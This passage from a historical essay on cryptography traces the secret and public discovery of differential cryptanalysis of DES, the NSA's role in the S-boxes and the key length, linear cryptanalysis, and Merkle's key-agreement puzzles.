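When it happens, the scrambling function adds no new difference, so the halves that were identical before the round stay identical. They then swap places and go through the S-boxes. Identical inputs always give identical outputs, so the pattern always survives this second round. The next swap brings the original difference back to the S-boxes, and the two-round pattern can start again.

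Over sixteen rounds, the attacker would need to be lucky eight times. The chance of that is about 1 in 2^63, which makes the attack slower than trying all 2^56 keys. But Biham and Shamir found ways to avoid matching the pattern in the first one or two rounds and the last one or two, so it has to hold for only twelve. The chance of six lucky rounds is (35/8192)^6, or about 1 in 2^47, and they estimated that the attack would need about 2^47 messages, or 160 trillion.

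In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir describe their attack as the first published one to break full DES in fewer than 2^55 steps. It requires fairly little computation because a simple check discards more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts as soon as they arrive, and the attacker analyses the remaining ones, about 2^36, in about 2^37 steps.

Collecting the messages is much harder. Coppersmith objects to comparing 2^47 chosen messages directly with 2^56 trial keys, because attackers can try keys on their own machines but need the victim's machine to encrypt the messages. The messages come to more than a million gigabytes. A chip that took 16 microseconds to encrypt each block would need about eighty years to encrypt them all.

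### How the designers held the probability down

Coppersmith's 1994 paper lists eight criteria for the S-boxes and three for the wiring between rounds. The first, (S-1), set the size of the boxes, which was the largest that would let the whole of DES fit on one chip in 1974. The second, (S-2), concerns linear equations and matters for a later attack. The other six work against differential cryptanalysis:

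- Two inputs that differ only among the four middle bits must give different outputs (S-3).
- Two inputs that differ in exactly one bit must give outputs that differ in at least two (S-4). The same applies to inputs that differ in exactly the two middle bits (S-5).
- Two inputs that differ in both of the first two bits and agree in the last two must not give the same output (S-6).
- For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference (S-7). The example of 110100 and 0010 is exactly at this limit.
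- A stricter limit applies to patterns in which three neighbouring S-boxes all give identical outputs (S-8).

An S-box is "active" in a round if its two inputs differ. Since (S-7) caps the attacker's chance at one quarter for each active box, the designers wanted every pattern to involve as many active boxes as possible.

Suppose only one box is active. Its neighbours share its outer bits and have no input difference, so its own inputs can differ only in the two middle bits. By (S-4) or (S-5), its outputs then differ in at least two bits. The wiring never sends two output bits from one box to the same box, so those bits involve at least two more boxes in the rounds before and after.

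Two active neighbours cannot both give identical outputs either. The first two bits of the left box's input difference are 0, because it shares them with the inactive box beyond it. If its outputs are identical, the last bit of its difference must be 1, because (S-3) rules out identical outputs for inputs that differ only in the middle bits. That bit is also the second bit of the right box's difference. By the same reasoning from the other side, the first bit of the right box's difference is 1 and its last two are 0. The right box's difference therefore starts with 11 and ends with 00, and (S-6) rules out identical outputs for any such difference.

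The attacker therefore needs at least three active boxes to make a difference vanish. A pattern with just one active box in every round is also impossible, because it would need two boxes that feed each other's middle bits, which the third wiring rule forbids. From these and similar arguments, Coppersmith finds that patterns other than the three-box one must average at least 1.6 active boxes per round.

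The designers could not rule out the three-box pattern, so they wrote (S-8) to make it as improbable as possible. They arranged the S-boxes to minimise the attacker's best chance across all eight positions around the block, and got it down to 35/8192. If all three boxes had been at the one-quarter limit set by (S-7), the chance would have been 1 in 64. Succeeding in six rounds would then have taken about 2^36 trials, or 69 billion. The chip that would need eighty years for the actual attack could encrypt that many blocks in thirteen days.

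### What IBM knew by 1974

Coppersmith says the IBM team knew of the attack in 1974 and called it the "T attack". He was in a position to know, because he helped strengthen the S-boxes against it. But he was writing twenty years later and quotes no document from 1974. He also acknowledges "strong opinions about DES and its history", and one purpose of his paper was to dispel the suspicion that IBM had hidden a weakness in the cipher.

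The cipher itself is better evidence for Coppersmith's account than a document of uncertain origin would be, because the government published DES for comment in 1975 and anyone can check that its tables satisfy the criteria. Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and five colleagues worked out several of the criteria from the tables in 1976. Criterion (S-8) is aimed at one particular differential pattern, so it is very unlikely to have come about by accident. Biham and Shamir also found, before Coppersmith had disclosed anything, that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker.

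The tables are weaker evidence of how far IBM had developed the attack. Coppersmith credits Biham and Shamir with the method of skipping the first and last rounds, and his figure for the number of messages is theirs. The IBM team clearly knew the basic method and the most dangerous pattern, but it is unclear whether they also knew how to make the attack on all sixteen rounds faster than a key search. So the first premise, that insiders already had the result, holds for the central idea, though nobody has shown that it holds for the complete attack Biham and Shamir published.

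### Whether the NSA found it independently

The best evidence from the period comes from a workshop that the National Bureau of Standards held in September 1976. Forty-two people from government, industry and universities attended, and critics asked why the entries in the S-boxes were not random. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the answer of "the designer", who is not named. He said that random entries would have made the cipher less secure. He also said that the team had derived its criteria independently, that some of them had turned out to match classified ones, and that the designers had agreed not to publish them.

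If the NSA already had classified criteria that matched IBM's, it had presumably found the attack that explained them. But the designer could have known only what the NSA chose to tell him, and the agency might have classified the criteria after seeing IBM's work. IBM also had a reason to call its work independent, because critics at the time suspected it of building what the NSA wanted. Still, the simplest reading of "coincided" is that IBM and the NSA each had their own list.

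The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports that IBM gave a slightly different explanation. The committee had investigated the NSA's part in DES through interviews and more than 200 pages of documents. IBM said that some sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing IBM's algorithms, and that the agency asked the company not to discuss it publicly. The workshop, however, heard about criteria that IBM had derived for itself. Both accounts could be true if the NSA's testers recognised something they already knew in IBM's design.

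The NSA's Hall of Honor citation, *Richard “Dickie” George*, credits George, one of the agency's mathematicians, with creating the technique and adds that academics took another eighteen years to rediscover it. Counting back from 1990 puts his discovery in 1972, two years before the date Coppersmith gives for IBM. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Codebreaker Dickie George Inducted Into National Cryptologic Hall of Honor* (2023), George made the discovery in the early 1970s and in 1974 joined the team that analysed IBM's submissions. Differential cryptanalysis was the team's main tool for checking DES.

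George's former and later employers made these statements when honouring him, and neither statement refers to a dated paper. The Hall of Honor's mistake about Ellis and Cocks also shows that its citations are not reliable about who did what. But George's claim agrees with what IBM's designer told the workshop more than forty years earlier, when no one was being honoured.

Steven Levy, whose book *Crypto* draws on interviews with the participants, reports that IBM's researchers found the attack independently in 1974 and that the NSA apparently already knew of it. *Personal tales from the virtual crypt* (2001), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, also says the IBM team invented the technique while designing DES. Walter Tuchman, who managed the project at IBM, told Levy that the NSA asked the team to mark its documents confidential. The team numbered them and locked them in safes.

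The testimony makes it likely that both organisations found the attack, and that the NSA found it first. The evidence for IBM is considerably stronger, because the cipher's design shows that the company knew about the attack.

### Who changed the S-boxes

The witnesses contradict one another more directly about how the NSA influenced the design. Alan Konheim, another member of the IBM team, recalled that they sent the S-boxes to Washington and got back a completely different set. George said much the same at a security conference in February 2011. "We had to change the S-boxes," he said, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). He said the originals were too weak to withstand practical attacks, and that the agency had seen no need to change anything else. *NSA's Role in the Development of DES* (George, 2011), the abstract of a talk, describes the NSA as working with IBM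 on the changes.

IBM publicly said the opposite. Its designer told the workshop in 1976 that the draft standard was "exactly as designed and submitted", and Tuchman said in a 1978 interview that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". The Senate committee took a middle position, finding that the NSA had "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures" but had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had made all the relevant decisions.

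One explanation is that the NSA influenced the requirements and IBM then built new tables to meet them. In *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Hughes (2004) says that a mainframe ran over a weekend, printing candidate S-boxes that met a set of mathematical requirements, and the chip designers picked the ones that took up the least space. Hughes had heard that the NSA played no part in the selection once the requirements were fixed. This is second-hand, but the designer also told the 1976 workshop that IBM had chosen from among the good S-boxes to keep the circuits small.

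On this reading, IBM's claim that it designed every table and George's claim that the NSA had the tables changed are both true. "Exactly as designed and submitted" would also be true if the changes came before the final submission. This reading does not explain Konheim's memory of receiving finished S-boxes from Washington, unless the NSA was sending back a set that IBM had generated to the agency's requirements. George spent a year reconstructing the story from documents of the period and found that the notes of the NSA's various teams did not all agree.

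An internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War* by Thomas Johnson, gives the agency a larger role in DES than the public statements of the 1970s did. The NSA released the passages on DES between 2008 and 2013, after outside organisations pressed for them. According to the history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked jointly with him on his modification of Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher. It also worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes and to protect the cipher against every attack except brute force, which means trying every key. Johnson's history is also the main source for what the agency did about brute force.

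### The shortening of the key

According to Johnson's history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible values, so the compromise left a brute-force attack with 256 times fewer keys to search than 64 bits would have. A 48-bit key would have reduced the search by another factor of 256.

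Accounts differ on the key's original length. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that the NSA cut the key by more than half, which fits Lucifer's 128-bit key but not a 64-bit one. Tuchman later said that limits on the chip's design had dictated the key size, but the Senate committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The committee and the agency's own historian agree that the NSA pressed for a shorter key, and their accounts are better evidence than Tuchman's recollection. IBM may still have found the chip's limits a persuasive argument for shortening the key.

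Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois at Chicago, regards the short key as deliberate sabotage. His *NSA’s influence on cryptographic standards* relies on a passage in Johnson's history about a debate inside the NSA. Some participants thought a single dominant standard might help the agency by driving out competitors and leaving it with fewer ciphers to worry about. They asked whether a standard could be secure against everything but "a massive brute force attack" yet "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by expensive means.

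The passage contains only a question raised in a debate, not a decision. But the agency then asked for a 48-bit key, which makes its answer fairly clear. The participants in the 1976 workshop, who did not know of this request, concluded that 48 bits would be too short for most applications.

Bernstein's stronger evidence concerns what the NSA said about the cost of an attack. In the cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), he recounts how Diffie and Hellman designed a machine that would cost $20 million and find a key in about a day. They put the cost at $5,000 per key and expected it to fall to about $50 within ten years. The NSA replied that the search would take something like 91 years, which made the attack some 30,000 times more expensive. The estimates at the government's workshops in 1976 also varied widely:

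| Who gave the estimate | Cost of the machine | Time to search all the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | about a day |
| An earlier workshop on computer technology | at least $72 million, ready by 1990 | about 20 hours, with a low chance of success |
| One participant's personal estimate | $200 million, ready by 1981 at the earliest | about a day, but nobody would ever build it |
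| National Bureau of Standards officials | existing machines | 17,000 years |

Diffie and Hellman were closest. The mathematician Susan Landau recounts that in the summer of 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a $250,000 machine that decrypted a DES message in 56 hours. Landau still thinks DES did well, because it stayed secure into the mid-1990s, several times as long as the government could reasonably have hoped. Bernstein points out that it remained an official standard until 2005, although the NSA had vouched for it for only up to ten years. According to George, the evaluators never expected DES to last so long, so they made no provision for lengthening the key.

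Diffie and Hellman also proposed a cheap modification to allow longer keys. Government contractors replied at the 1976 workshop that DES was already close to the limit of what would fit on a chip, and that a longer key might delay production by one or two years. Bernstein asks how such a delay could justify a breakable standard for the next ten years. This is a good objection, although a user in 1976 who needed more security could encrypt twice with two chips, as the workshop's report recommended.

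"Sabotage" describes only half of what the NSA did, because the agency also helped strengthen the S-boxes. Bernstein's slides quote the history on Tuchman's clearance and on the 48-bit key, but leave out the sentence between them about the S-boxes. Anyone clever enough to find a mathematical shortcut can use it, even with little money, whereas brute force favours whoever can afford the largest machine. An agency that wanted American banks to be safe from most attackers, but still wanted to read some DES traffic itself, would therefore have closed the shortcuts and shortened the key. The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, so it evidently thought the cipher good enough for serious use.

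The two policies also differed in how visible they were to the public. The key length was public, so outsiders could calculate what it would cost to break the cipher, as Diffie and Hellman did before the government adopted the standard. Outsiders could not tell that the S-boxes made the cipher stronger, because that required knowing about a secret attack. Some of the workshop's participants argued unsuccessfully that IBM should be free to publish principles it had discovered itself, even if the government considered them classified.

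### The attack that the criteria missed

While Coppersmith was preparing his paper, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis. This attack looks for simple equations between input and output bits that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. Each equation gives the attacker a little statistical information about the key, and with enough messages the attacker can work out the key. Coppersmith considered linear cryptanalysis stronger than differential cryptanalysis in two respects. It needs about a tenth as much text, and the attacker can use any messages whose contents they happen to know, without having to choose them.

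The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, so S-boxes that were close to linear would have exposed the whole cipher to attacks based on linear approximations. IBM's designers therefore used criterion (S-2) to exclude any S-box in which a linear equation in the input bits correctly predicted an output bit much more or less often than half the time.

But the criterion tested the four output bits only one at a time, which is not enough. Suppose three output bits behave like independent coin tosses, and the fourth is the XOR of those three and the first input bit. Each output bit alone looks unrelated to the input, but the XOR of all four always equals the first input bit, which gives the attacker a perfect linear equation.

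A stronger criterion, which Coppersmith calls (S-2'), would apply the same test to all fifteen combinations of the four output bits. This would have required little extra checking. Coppersmith writes that "to the best of my recollection" it was not among the criteria. He thinks the weaker rule still gave DES some resistance to linear cryptanalysis, and that the stronger one would have given it more, as would larger S-boxes or more rounds. He also judged that linear cryptanalysis was no practical threat to DES because it required so much text that was difficult to collect. In 1994 Matsui used it in the first experimental break of the full cipher.

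Bellovin (2004), in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, writes that "they did not know about linear cryptanalysis", but his source is Coppersmith's paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The lack of a design criterion against linear cryptanalysis is good evidence that IBM did not know of it. A team that had spent seventeen person-years analysing the cipher, and had ordered its S-boxes to resist a single differential pattern, would surely have added a simple rule against a stronger attack if it had known of one. The first premise therefore fails for IBM in the case of linear cryptanalysis.

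The NSA might have known of linear cryptanalysis and kept it from IBM. George said that one of the agency's two aims was to ensure that no attack on DES was better than brute force, and in 1978 the Senate committee reported that the NSA had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES was free of statistical or mathematical weaknesses. If both statements were sincere, the agency did not know of linear cryptanalysis. But the NSA would have said the same if it had wanted to keep such an attack for its own use, and no released document shows whether it had one.

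## How long the leads were, and why length does not settle the value of rediscovery

A lead is the time between a secret discovery and the first public discovery of the same result. The known leads range from zero to about sixteen years.

| Result | Earliest evidence of secret discovery | First public discovery | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
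| Encryption based on factorising | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Two-pass key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM team, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, August 1990 | about 16 years |
| Digital signatures | none known | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | none known |
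| Knapsack schemes | none, according to Ellis | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | none |
| Linear cryptanalysis | none known | Matsui, 1993 | none known |

Some of these dates are open to argument. RSA reached a journal only in February 1978, and counting to that date gives Cocks a lead of more than four years. For differential cryptanalysis, Coppersmith lists several steps towards publication. In 1988 Bert den Boer attacked a four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, by comparing the encryptions of two related messages, which already involved some of the ideas. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES cut down to eight rounds but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. That August Shamir explained it at the Crypto '90 conference. *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (Gilmore, 1990)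 describes it as the biggest news there. The starting date is also uncertain, because 1974 comes from Coppersmith's memory and the NSA's claim for George would move it back to 1972. The lead was therefore between fourteen and eighteen years.

An institution can be far ahead on one result and behind on the next. GCHQ's three documented leads average about three years and four months, or two years if signatures and knapsack schemes count as leads of zero, but neither average would have helped anyone in 1977 guess whether GCHQ already had a particular idea. IBM's record is even more uneven. Its designers were sixteen years ahead on one attack against their S-boxes and apparently had no lead at all on another, although one of their criteria came close to guarding against it.

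### The dispute over the NSA's general lead

People still ask how far ahead the NSA is. In an online discussion about whether secrecy can preserve a technological advantage, one participant wrote that the agency was generally believed to be about thirty years ahead of public cryptography. Another offered to bet against this at fifteen to one, and thought a broad lead of three years was plausible, or ten years in a narrow specialty that few outsiders worked on.

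The first participant cited the strengthening of DES, the early knowledge of public-key cryptography and the NSA's promotion of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator with a suspected back door. The sceptic replied that these amounted to a lead of five years at most. Outside researchers had noticed the problem with the generator soon after it became a standard, and IBM had developed differential cryptanalysis and then given it to the NSA.

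A lead of thirty years is longer than any documented, but five years is too short for differential cryptanalysis. The testimony from 1976 and from George suggests that the NSA did not need IBM to tell it about the attack. Even if it did, academics were still sixteen years behind the people who knew. The sceptic has a stronger case about the generator, because planting a weakness in a standard does not require mathematics that outsiders lack. A general lead of three years is compatible with a lead of sixteen years on one attack, so much of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number.

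Brian Snow, once technical director of the NSA's defensive side, also gave an estimate, telling a panel in 2010 that the agency was ahead by "a small handful of years, on average" (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*, which covers the same panel, adds that Snow said the gap was huge in the 1980s and that the agency had been losing ground for the twenty years since. An internal NSA history from 1988 had predicted this decline, remarking that academic mathematicians were "slowly but surely discovering our secrets" and that "our lead is bound to diminish" (quoted in Moreau, 2019, *NSA FOIA*).

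Snow gave one reason for the advantage: "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." Schneier (2013), in *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, makes the same point and adds that the wider American codebreaking programme spent $440 million a year on research and technology, probably more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptographic research. But an organisation that reads everything public and has even one unpublished result knows more than the public does, so it could stay ahead in this sense even if outsiders made most of the discoveries.

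Shamir, who was on the same panel, disagreed. He had searched hundreds of declassified titles from the NSA's technical journals and found nothing on public-key cryptography, which he took as proof that the agency was far behind. Snow answered that people who invent the same thing independently don't always use the same terms. He had a point, since GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and the NSA knew of Williamson's work by 1976. But the NSA could have learned of the idea from an ally without developing it, so the missing titles are still weak evidence that it did little with public-key cryptography in those years.

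Hellman recalled on the panel that all his colleagues had called cryptography a waste of time. They told him the NSA had a massive budget and decades of experience, so he would find nothing it did not already have, and if he did, it would classify his work. This is the same argument tested here, but made before the discoveries. His colleagues were broadly right about public-key encryption, which secret researchers already had, but wrong about knapsack schemes and, as far as anyone knows, about signatures.

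### What an NSA employee thought of academic research

Some of the unevenness probably arose because the two sides wanted to know different things. An NSA employee attended Eurocrypt '92, a leading academic conference, and reviewed almost every talk for an internal newsletter (*CRYPTOLOG 126*, 1994, since declassified). The reviewer thought the scholarship extremely good but found "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". It was good news because the academics had proposed no new ciphers and, in the reviewer's opinion, had found no new ways to break old ones.

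The reviewer had the least patience with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and read something more interesting during the session on them. In *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the "philosophic wing" the review mocks introduced several ideas in the 1980s that transformed the field. Three of its members have since won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Aaronson also warns that these are one opinionated employee's complaints, not NSA policy. Others at the agency may have cared about zero-knowledge proofs, but nothing in the review gives reason to expect a long secret lead in them.

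The comments on codebreaking are harder to interpret. One talk presented a new attack on FEAL by Mitsuru Matsui and a colleague, which Matsui soon developed into linear cryptanalysis. The reviewer noted that the attack seemed to need quite a bit less text than its predecessors, remarked that it had become popular to pick on FEAL, and moved on. Perhaps the NSA already knew the method, or perhaps the reviewer missed its importance. The reviewer's description of differential cryptanalysis as "introduced outside" by Shamir is more revealing, because the word "outside" implies that people inside had known of it too.

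Another talk applied differential cryptanalysis to a single round of MD5, an algorithm that condenses a message of any length into 128 bits. The reviewer admired the analysis but saw no reason to think an attacker could handle consecutive rounds together. Outside researchers found serious weaknesses in MD5 within a few years and broke it completely in 2004. Boaz Barak, a cryptographer who commented on Aaronson's post, concluded that the NSA did not seem to know these attacks were coming, although he would have expected it to be far ahead in this area. But the review was marked only CONFIDENTIAL, so a reviewer who knew of a secret attack on MD5 might have left it out.

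### The leads that historians cannot count

We know only about leads that somebody has disclosed, and disclosure is not random. Ellis says at the start of his history that he will mention only techniques that are already public, so he could include only ideas that academics had found by 1987. If GCHQ had made another discovery in 1973 that nobody outside had repeated, he would have left it out, and its lead would by then have been longer than any he describes. Similarly, a historian listing known leads in 1989 would have missed differential cryptanalysis, which was already fifteen years ahead of the public. The table omits any leads that are still running, and these may include the longest.

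There is also a bias in the other direction, because an agency has good reason to publicise the ideas it had first and little reason to list those it missed. Ellis's admission that GCHQ had not anticipated knapsack schemes is unusual. Without a complete list of hits and misses, nobody can work out how often a public discovery repeats a secret one.

Complete records are a long way off. Glenn Stahly's 1988 history, *Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)*, which predicted the shrinking lead, first became public in 2019, in a version that Young (2019), in *NSA FOIA*, described as "heavily redacted". Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, reports that the NSA has since released it again with only slightly fewer redactions. A reader of Schneier's blog noticed that the NSA had left the index intact. According to the index, page 13,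 which is completely blank, covers Alan Turing, the codebreaker Bill Tutte and Tunny, the British name for a German cipher machine of the Second World War. If the NSA still withholds a page about wartime codebreaking, much of which is public elsewhere, it may withhold its work from the 1980s for decades.

The public record does not show whether the NSA knew of linear cryptanalysis before it was published, so people have guessed. In a 2015 exchange, one contributor suggested that the NSA strengthened DES against the differential attack because IBM knew of it, but not against the linear attack, which only the agency knew. Dillinger (2015) replied in *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* that the NSA calls a cipher secure if no attack is easier than guessing the key. On this view, the agency cut the key to 56 bits to match the best attack it knew, and would have cut it to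 54 if it had known of linear cryptanalysis. But the NSA had asked for 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise with IBM, so we can't infer from the key length which attacks the agency knew. For now, the table can list only "none known" for linear cryptanalysis.

Schneier thought in 2013 that the NSA very probably had techniques unknown to academics, but he doubted that they mattered much in practice. Brute force could then break keys of somewhat under 80 bits at most, and modern ciphers use at least 128. A secret attack would have to cut the work by the equivalent of 48 bits, a factor of about 280 trillion, before the agency could use it to read anyone's messages. An attack that cut the work by only 20 bits might put the agency many years ahead without letting it read anything.

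### The counterfactual date

We can't judge the value of a rediscovery from the length of the lead, even if we measure the lead perfectly. The lead ends on the day of the public discovery, and any good the discovery does comes afterwards. Its value depends on how long the public would otherwise have had to wait for it.

Call the date at which the public would have had the result without its actual discoverers the counterfactual date. It is the date of the next independent public discovery or of a release by the insiders, whichever would have come first. The value of the public discovery is then

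V = Σ (Pₜ − Sₜ), summed over the years t from D until C,

where D is the date of the public discovery and C is the counterfactual date. Pₜ is the benefit to the public in year t if the result is public. Sₜ is the benefit the public would have received in that year anyway from secret use, for example through a product that insiders had quietly made safer.

Suppose academics publish a result in 1980 that is worth 10 units a year to the public, and other academics would have found it in 1986. With no secret discovery, the publication is worth 6 × 10 = 60 units. Now suppose an agency had already found the result in secret, but did nothing with it and would never have released it. The publication is still worth 60 units, whether the agency found the result in 1964 or in 1979.

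A secret discovery can lower the value of the public one only if the agency uses the result to benefit the public or would have released it anyway. If the agency's use gives the public 4 units a year, publication adds only 6 a year, or 36 in total. If the agency would have released the result in 1983, publication brings it forward by only three years and is worth 30 units. If both are true, the value falls to 18. In the earlier example of the doctoral student, r was the fraction of its value that a repeated result keeps. Here r is 1 if neither is true and 0.3 if both are.

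Sₜ can also be negative. An agency harms people when it uses a secret attack to read their messages while they think their cipher is safe. Publishing the attack then lets them switch to a better cipher, so the secret discovery makes the public rediscovery more valuable.

The length of the lead can still matter indirectly. Insiders who have had a result for longer have had more time to use it, which may raise Sₜ. But a long lead also suggests that outsiders found the result difficult, and so that the counterfactual date is later. If outsiders had had a one-in-five chance of discovering differential cryptanalysis in each year after 1974, they would have had only about a 3% chance of failing for sixteen years in a row. Their yearly chance was therefore probably lower, at least for most of that time, though it must have risen as academic cryptography grew, since den Boer and Murphy were working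 along similar lines by the end. So a sixteen-year lead can be evidence that the rediscovery was valuable, contrary to the second premise, that finding a result again adds nothing.

### Release came after rediscovery

In both historical cases, the insiders disclosed their earlier work only after outsiders had published. GCHQ released its account of public-key cryptography in December 1997, twenty-one years after *New Directions in Cryptography*. As late as March 1994, the NSA's newsletter called Cocks's priority over RSA a "poorly kept secret" that was still officially classified. The *IBM Journal of Research and Development* received Coppersmith's paper on DES in March 1993 and published it in May 1994, almost four years after Shamir's talk at Crypto '90.

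The reasons for secrecy explain why the insiders disclosed their work after outsiders had published. Under the rule that Ellis described, insiders reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit, and publication by an outsider is the obvious proof of that. Biham and Shamir's publication of differential cryptanalysis removed IBM's main reason for staying silent about the design of DES. The argument that the insiders could have told the world themselves relies on accounts that they released because outsiders had already published the same discoveries.

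The agencies remained reluctant to discuss differential cryptanalysis even after it had been published. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (2008), Farquhar recalls asking an officer of Australia's signals-intelligence agency in the late 1990s what name the allied agencies used for the technique. The officer thought about it and declined to answer.

The secret work might have been released even without rediscovery. *NY Times on history of public key crypto* (1997), a mailing-list copy of a newspaper article, quotes a GCHQ spokesman who attributed the 1997 disclosure to a "pan-governmental drive for openness" under the new Labour government. Agencies also release old papers when they no longer need them. BBC's *Alan Turing papers on code breaking released by GCHQ* reports that GCHQ published two of Turing's codebreaking papers in 2012, after some seventy years, and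 that one of its mathematicians explained that it had "squeezed the juice" out of them. In November 2020, the NSA approved the release of a secret textbook, Callimahos (1977), *Military Cryptanalytics, Part III*, forty-three years after its date.

These examples suggest that eventual release is likely but very slow. A delay of 43 to 70 years would have put the release of Cocks's note between 2016 and 2043. GCHQ's scan of the note came out in 2016, 39 years after the mathematics became public.

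The drive for openness is also weak evidence of what GCHQ would have done with a secret that outsiders had not rediscovered. By 1997 public-key cryptography was protecting commerce on the internet, and admitting to an early discovery did the agency no harm. Even so, it had withheld the same history ten years earlier. If no academic had found the idea, GCHQ would have had to decide whether to give every foreign army a way to share keys electronically, and Ellis's rule would have been a reason not to.

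A leak is perhaps more plausible than an official release. Diffie heard rumours of the British work in the early 1980s, and the NSA's reviewer clearly thought the secret had spread. But the idea had already been published by then, and the rumours were about who had it first, so they are poor evidence that the idea itself would have leaked. IBM's secret is a better test, since the company's engineers were civilians working on a commercial product and had ample opportunity to leak it. They seem to have kept the attack secret for sixteen years. In both cases, then, the counterfactual date depends mainly on how soon another outsider would have made the discovery.

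## What the public discovery of public-key cryptography was worth

GCHQ's knowledge of public-key cryptography did almost nothing for the public while it stayed secret, so the benefit from secret use in the value formula is close to zero. The agency never built Cocks's scheme, and the NSA did not deploy its public-key telephone, the STU-III, until the second half of the 1980s. GCHQ also showed no sign of releasing the idea before outsiders published it, so the value of the public discovery depends on how soon another outsider would have made it.

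The secret did not even reach everyone in government who could have used it. One of the leading American designers of systems for verifying arms-control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*, according to Times Higher Education, and started work on them immediately. By 1986, RSA was running inside sealed boxes of instruments around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Americans needed to know that nobody had altered the readings, and the Soviets wanted to see what the boxes were sending. If the boxes had used an ordinary cipher, the key that let the Soviets read the data would also have let them forge it. Digital signatures let them check every reading, while only the sealed box could sign one.

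### Ralph Merkle's independent discovery

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle was an undergraduate at Berkeley taking a course in computer security. In his *Project Proposal* (1974), he asked how two sites could set up secure communication over an insecure line if they had arranged nothing beforehand and the enemy knew everything they knew. In his first method, which he assured readers was not a joke, both sites guess keywords, scramble them with a function that nobody can reverse, and exchange the results. If two scrambled guesses match, the sites have a keyword in common.

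The method works because a match is easier to find than a particular keyword. If there are a trillion possible keywords and each site guesses a million, the two sites can expect about one match. An eavesdropper has to scramble keywords until he finds the one that matched, which takes about half a trillion attempts.

The proposal also had a "Method 2", in which one site would disguise a reversible encryption technique as an irreversible one and send it to the other site. The other site would encrypt messages with it, and only someone who held the original technique could decrypt them. Merkle had no practical way to carry this out, but it is the idea of public-key encryption, which Diffie conceived in May 1975.

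Merkle recalls that the lecturer, Lance Hoffman, rejected the proposal and showed little interest in a simpler version, so Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea. Bob Fabry, also on the Berkeley faculty, immediately saw the idea's value and told him to publish it. Merkle sent a paper to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in August 1975. An anonymous "experienced cryptography expert" advised against publication, saying that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking" and that sending key information unencrypted was extremely dangerous.

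The editor, Susan Graham, turned the paper down in a letter of 22 October 1975 (Graham, 1975). She was bothered that Merkle cited no earlier work and asked whether anyone else had investigated the approach and, if so, why they had rejected it. Ellis had investigated it more than five years earlier and proved that it could work. If his report had been public, Merkle could have cited it to answer both the editor and the expert.

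The journal finally published the paper in April 1978. By then Merkle had replaced guessing with puzzles. One party sends many puzzles, each containing an identifying number and a key, encrypted weakly enough to break by trial and error. The other party picks one at random, breaks it and sends back the identifying number, and both then use the key from that puzzle. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle contains that number without breaking them one by one.

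If there are a million puzzles and each takes a second to break, the recipient works for one second and the eavesdropper for about half a million seconds, or nearly six days. This advantage is real but modest, because an agency with a thousand such computers would need less than ten minutes. As Merkle explains in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, the eavesdropper's work grows as the square of the users' work, so the users must do ten times as much work to make the eavesdropper work a hundred times as long. Diffie–Hellman key exchange gives the users a far larger advantage for far less effort.

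### How much sooner the public had the idea

Merkle's paper is the best evidence that the public would probably have learned of public-key cryptography soon afterward even without Diffie and Hellman. The paper, which showed that strangers can agree on a key over an open line, came out in April 1978, seventeen months after *New Directions in Cryptography*. The journal might have taken longer to accept it if Diffie and Hellman had not already made the idea respectable. But Merkle stayed with that journal partly to keep his original submission date, and he might have published sooner elsewhere.

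The discussions and announcements that led Diffie to the idea were also public, and other people were hearing and reading them. *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, by the computer scientist Paul van Oorschot, traces Diffie's interest in signatures to 1970, when a colleague at Stanford was talking about buying and selling through home terminals. The government's plan for a standard cipher then made Diffie wonder whether a designer could hide a trapdoor in a cipher, which is close to the idea of a private key.

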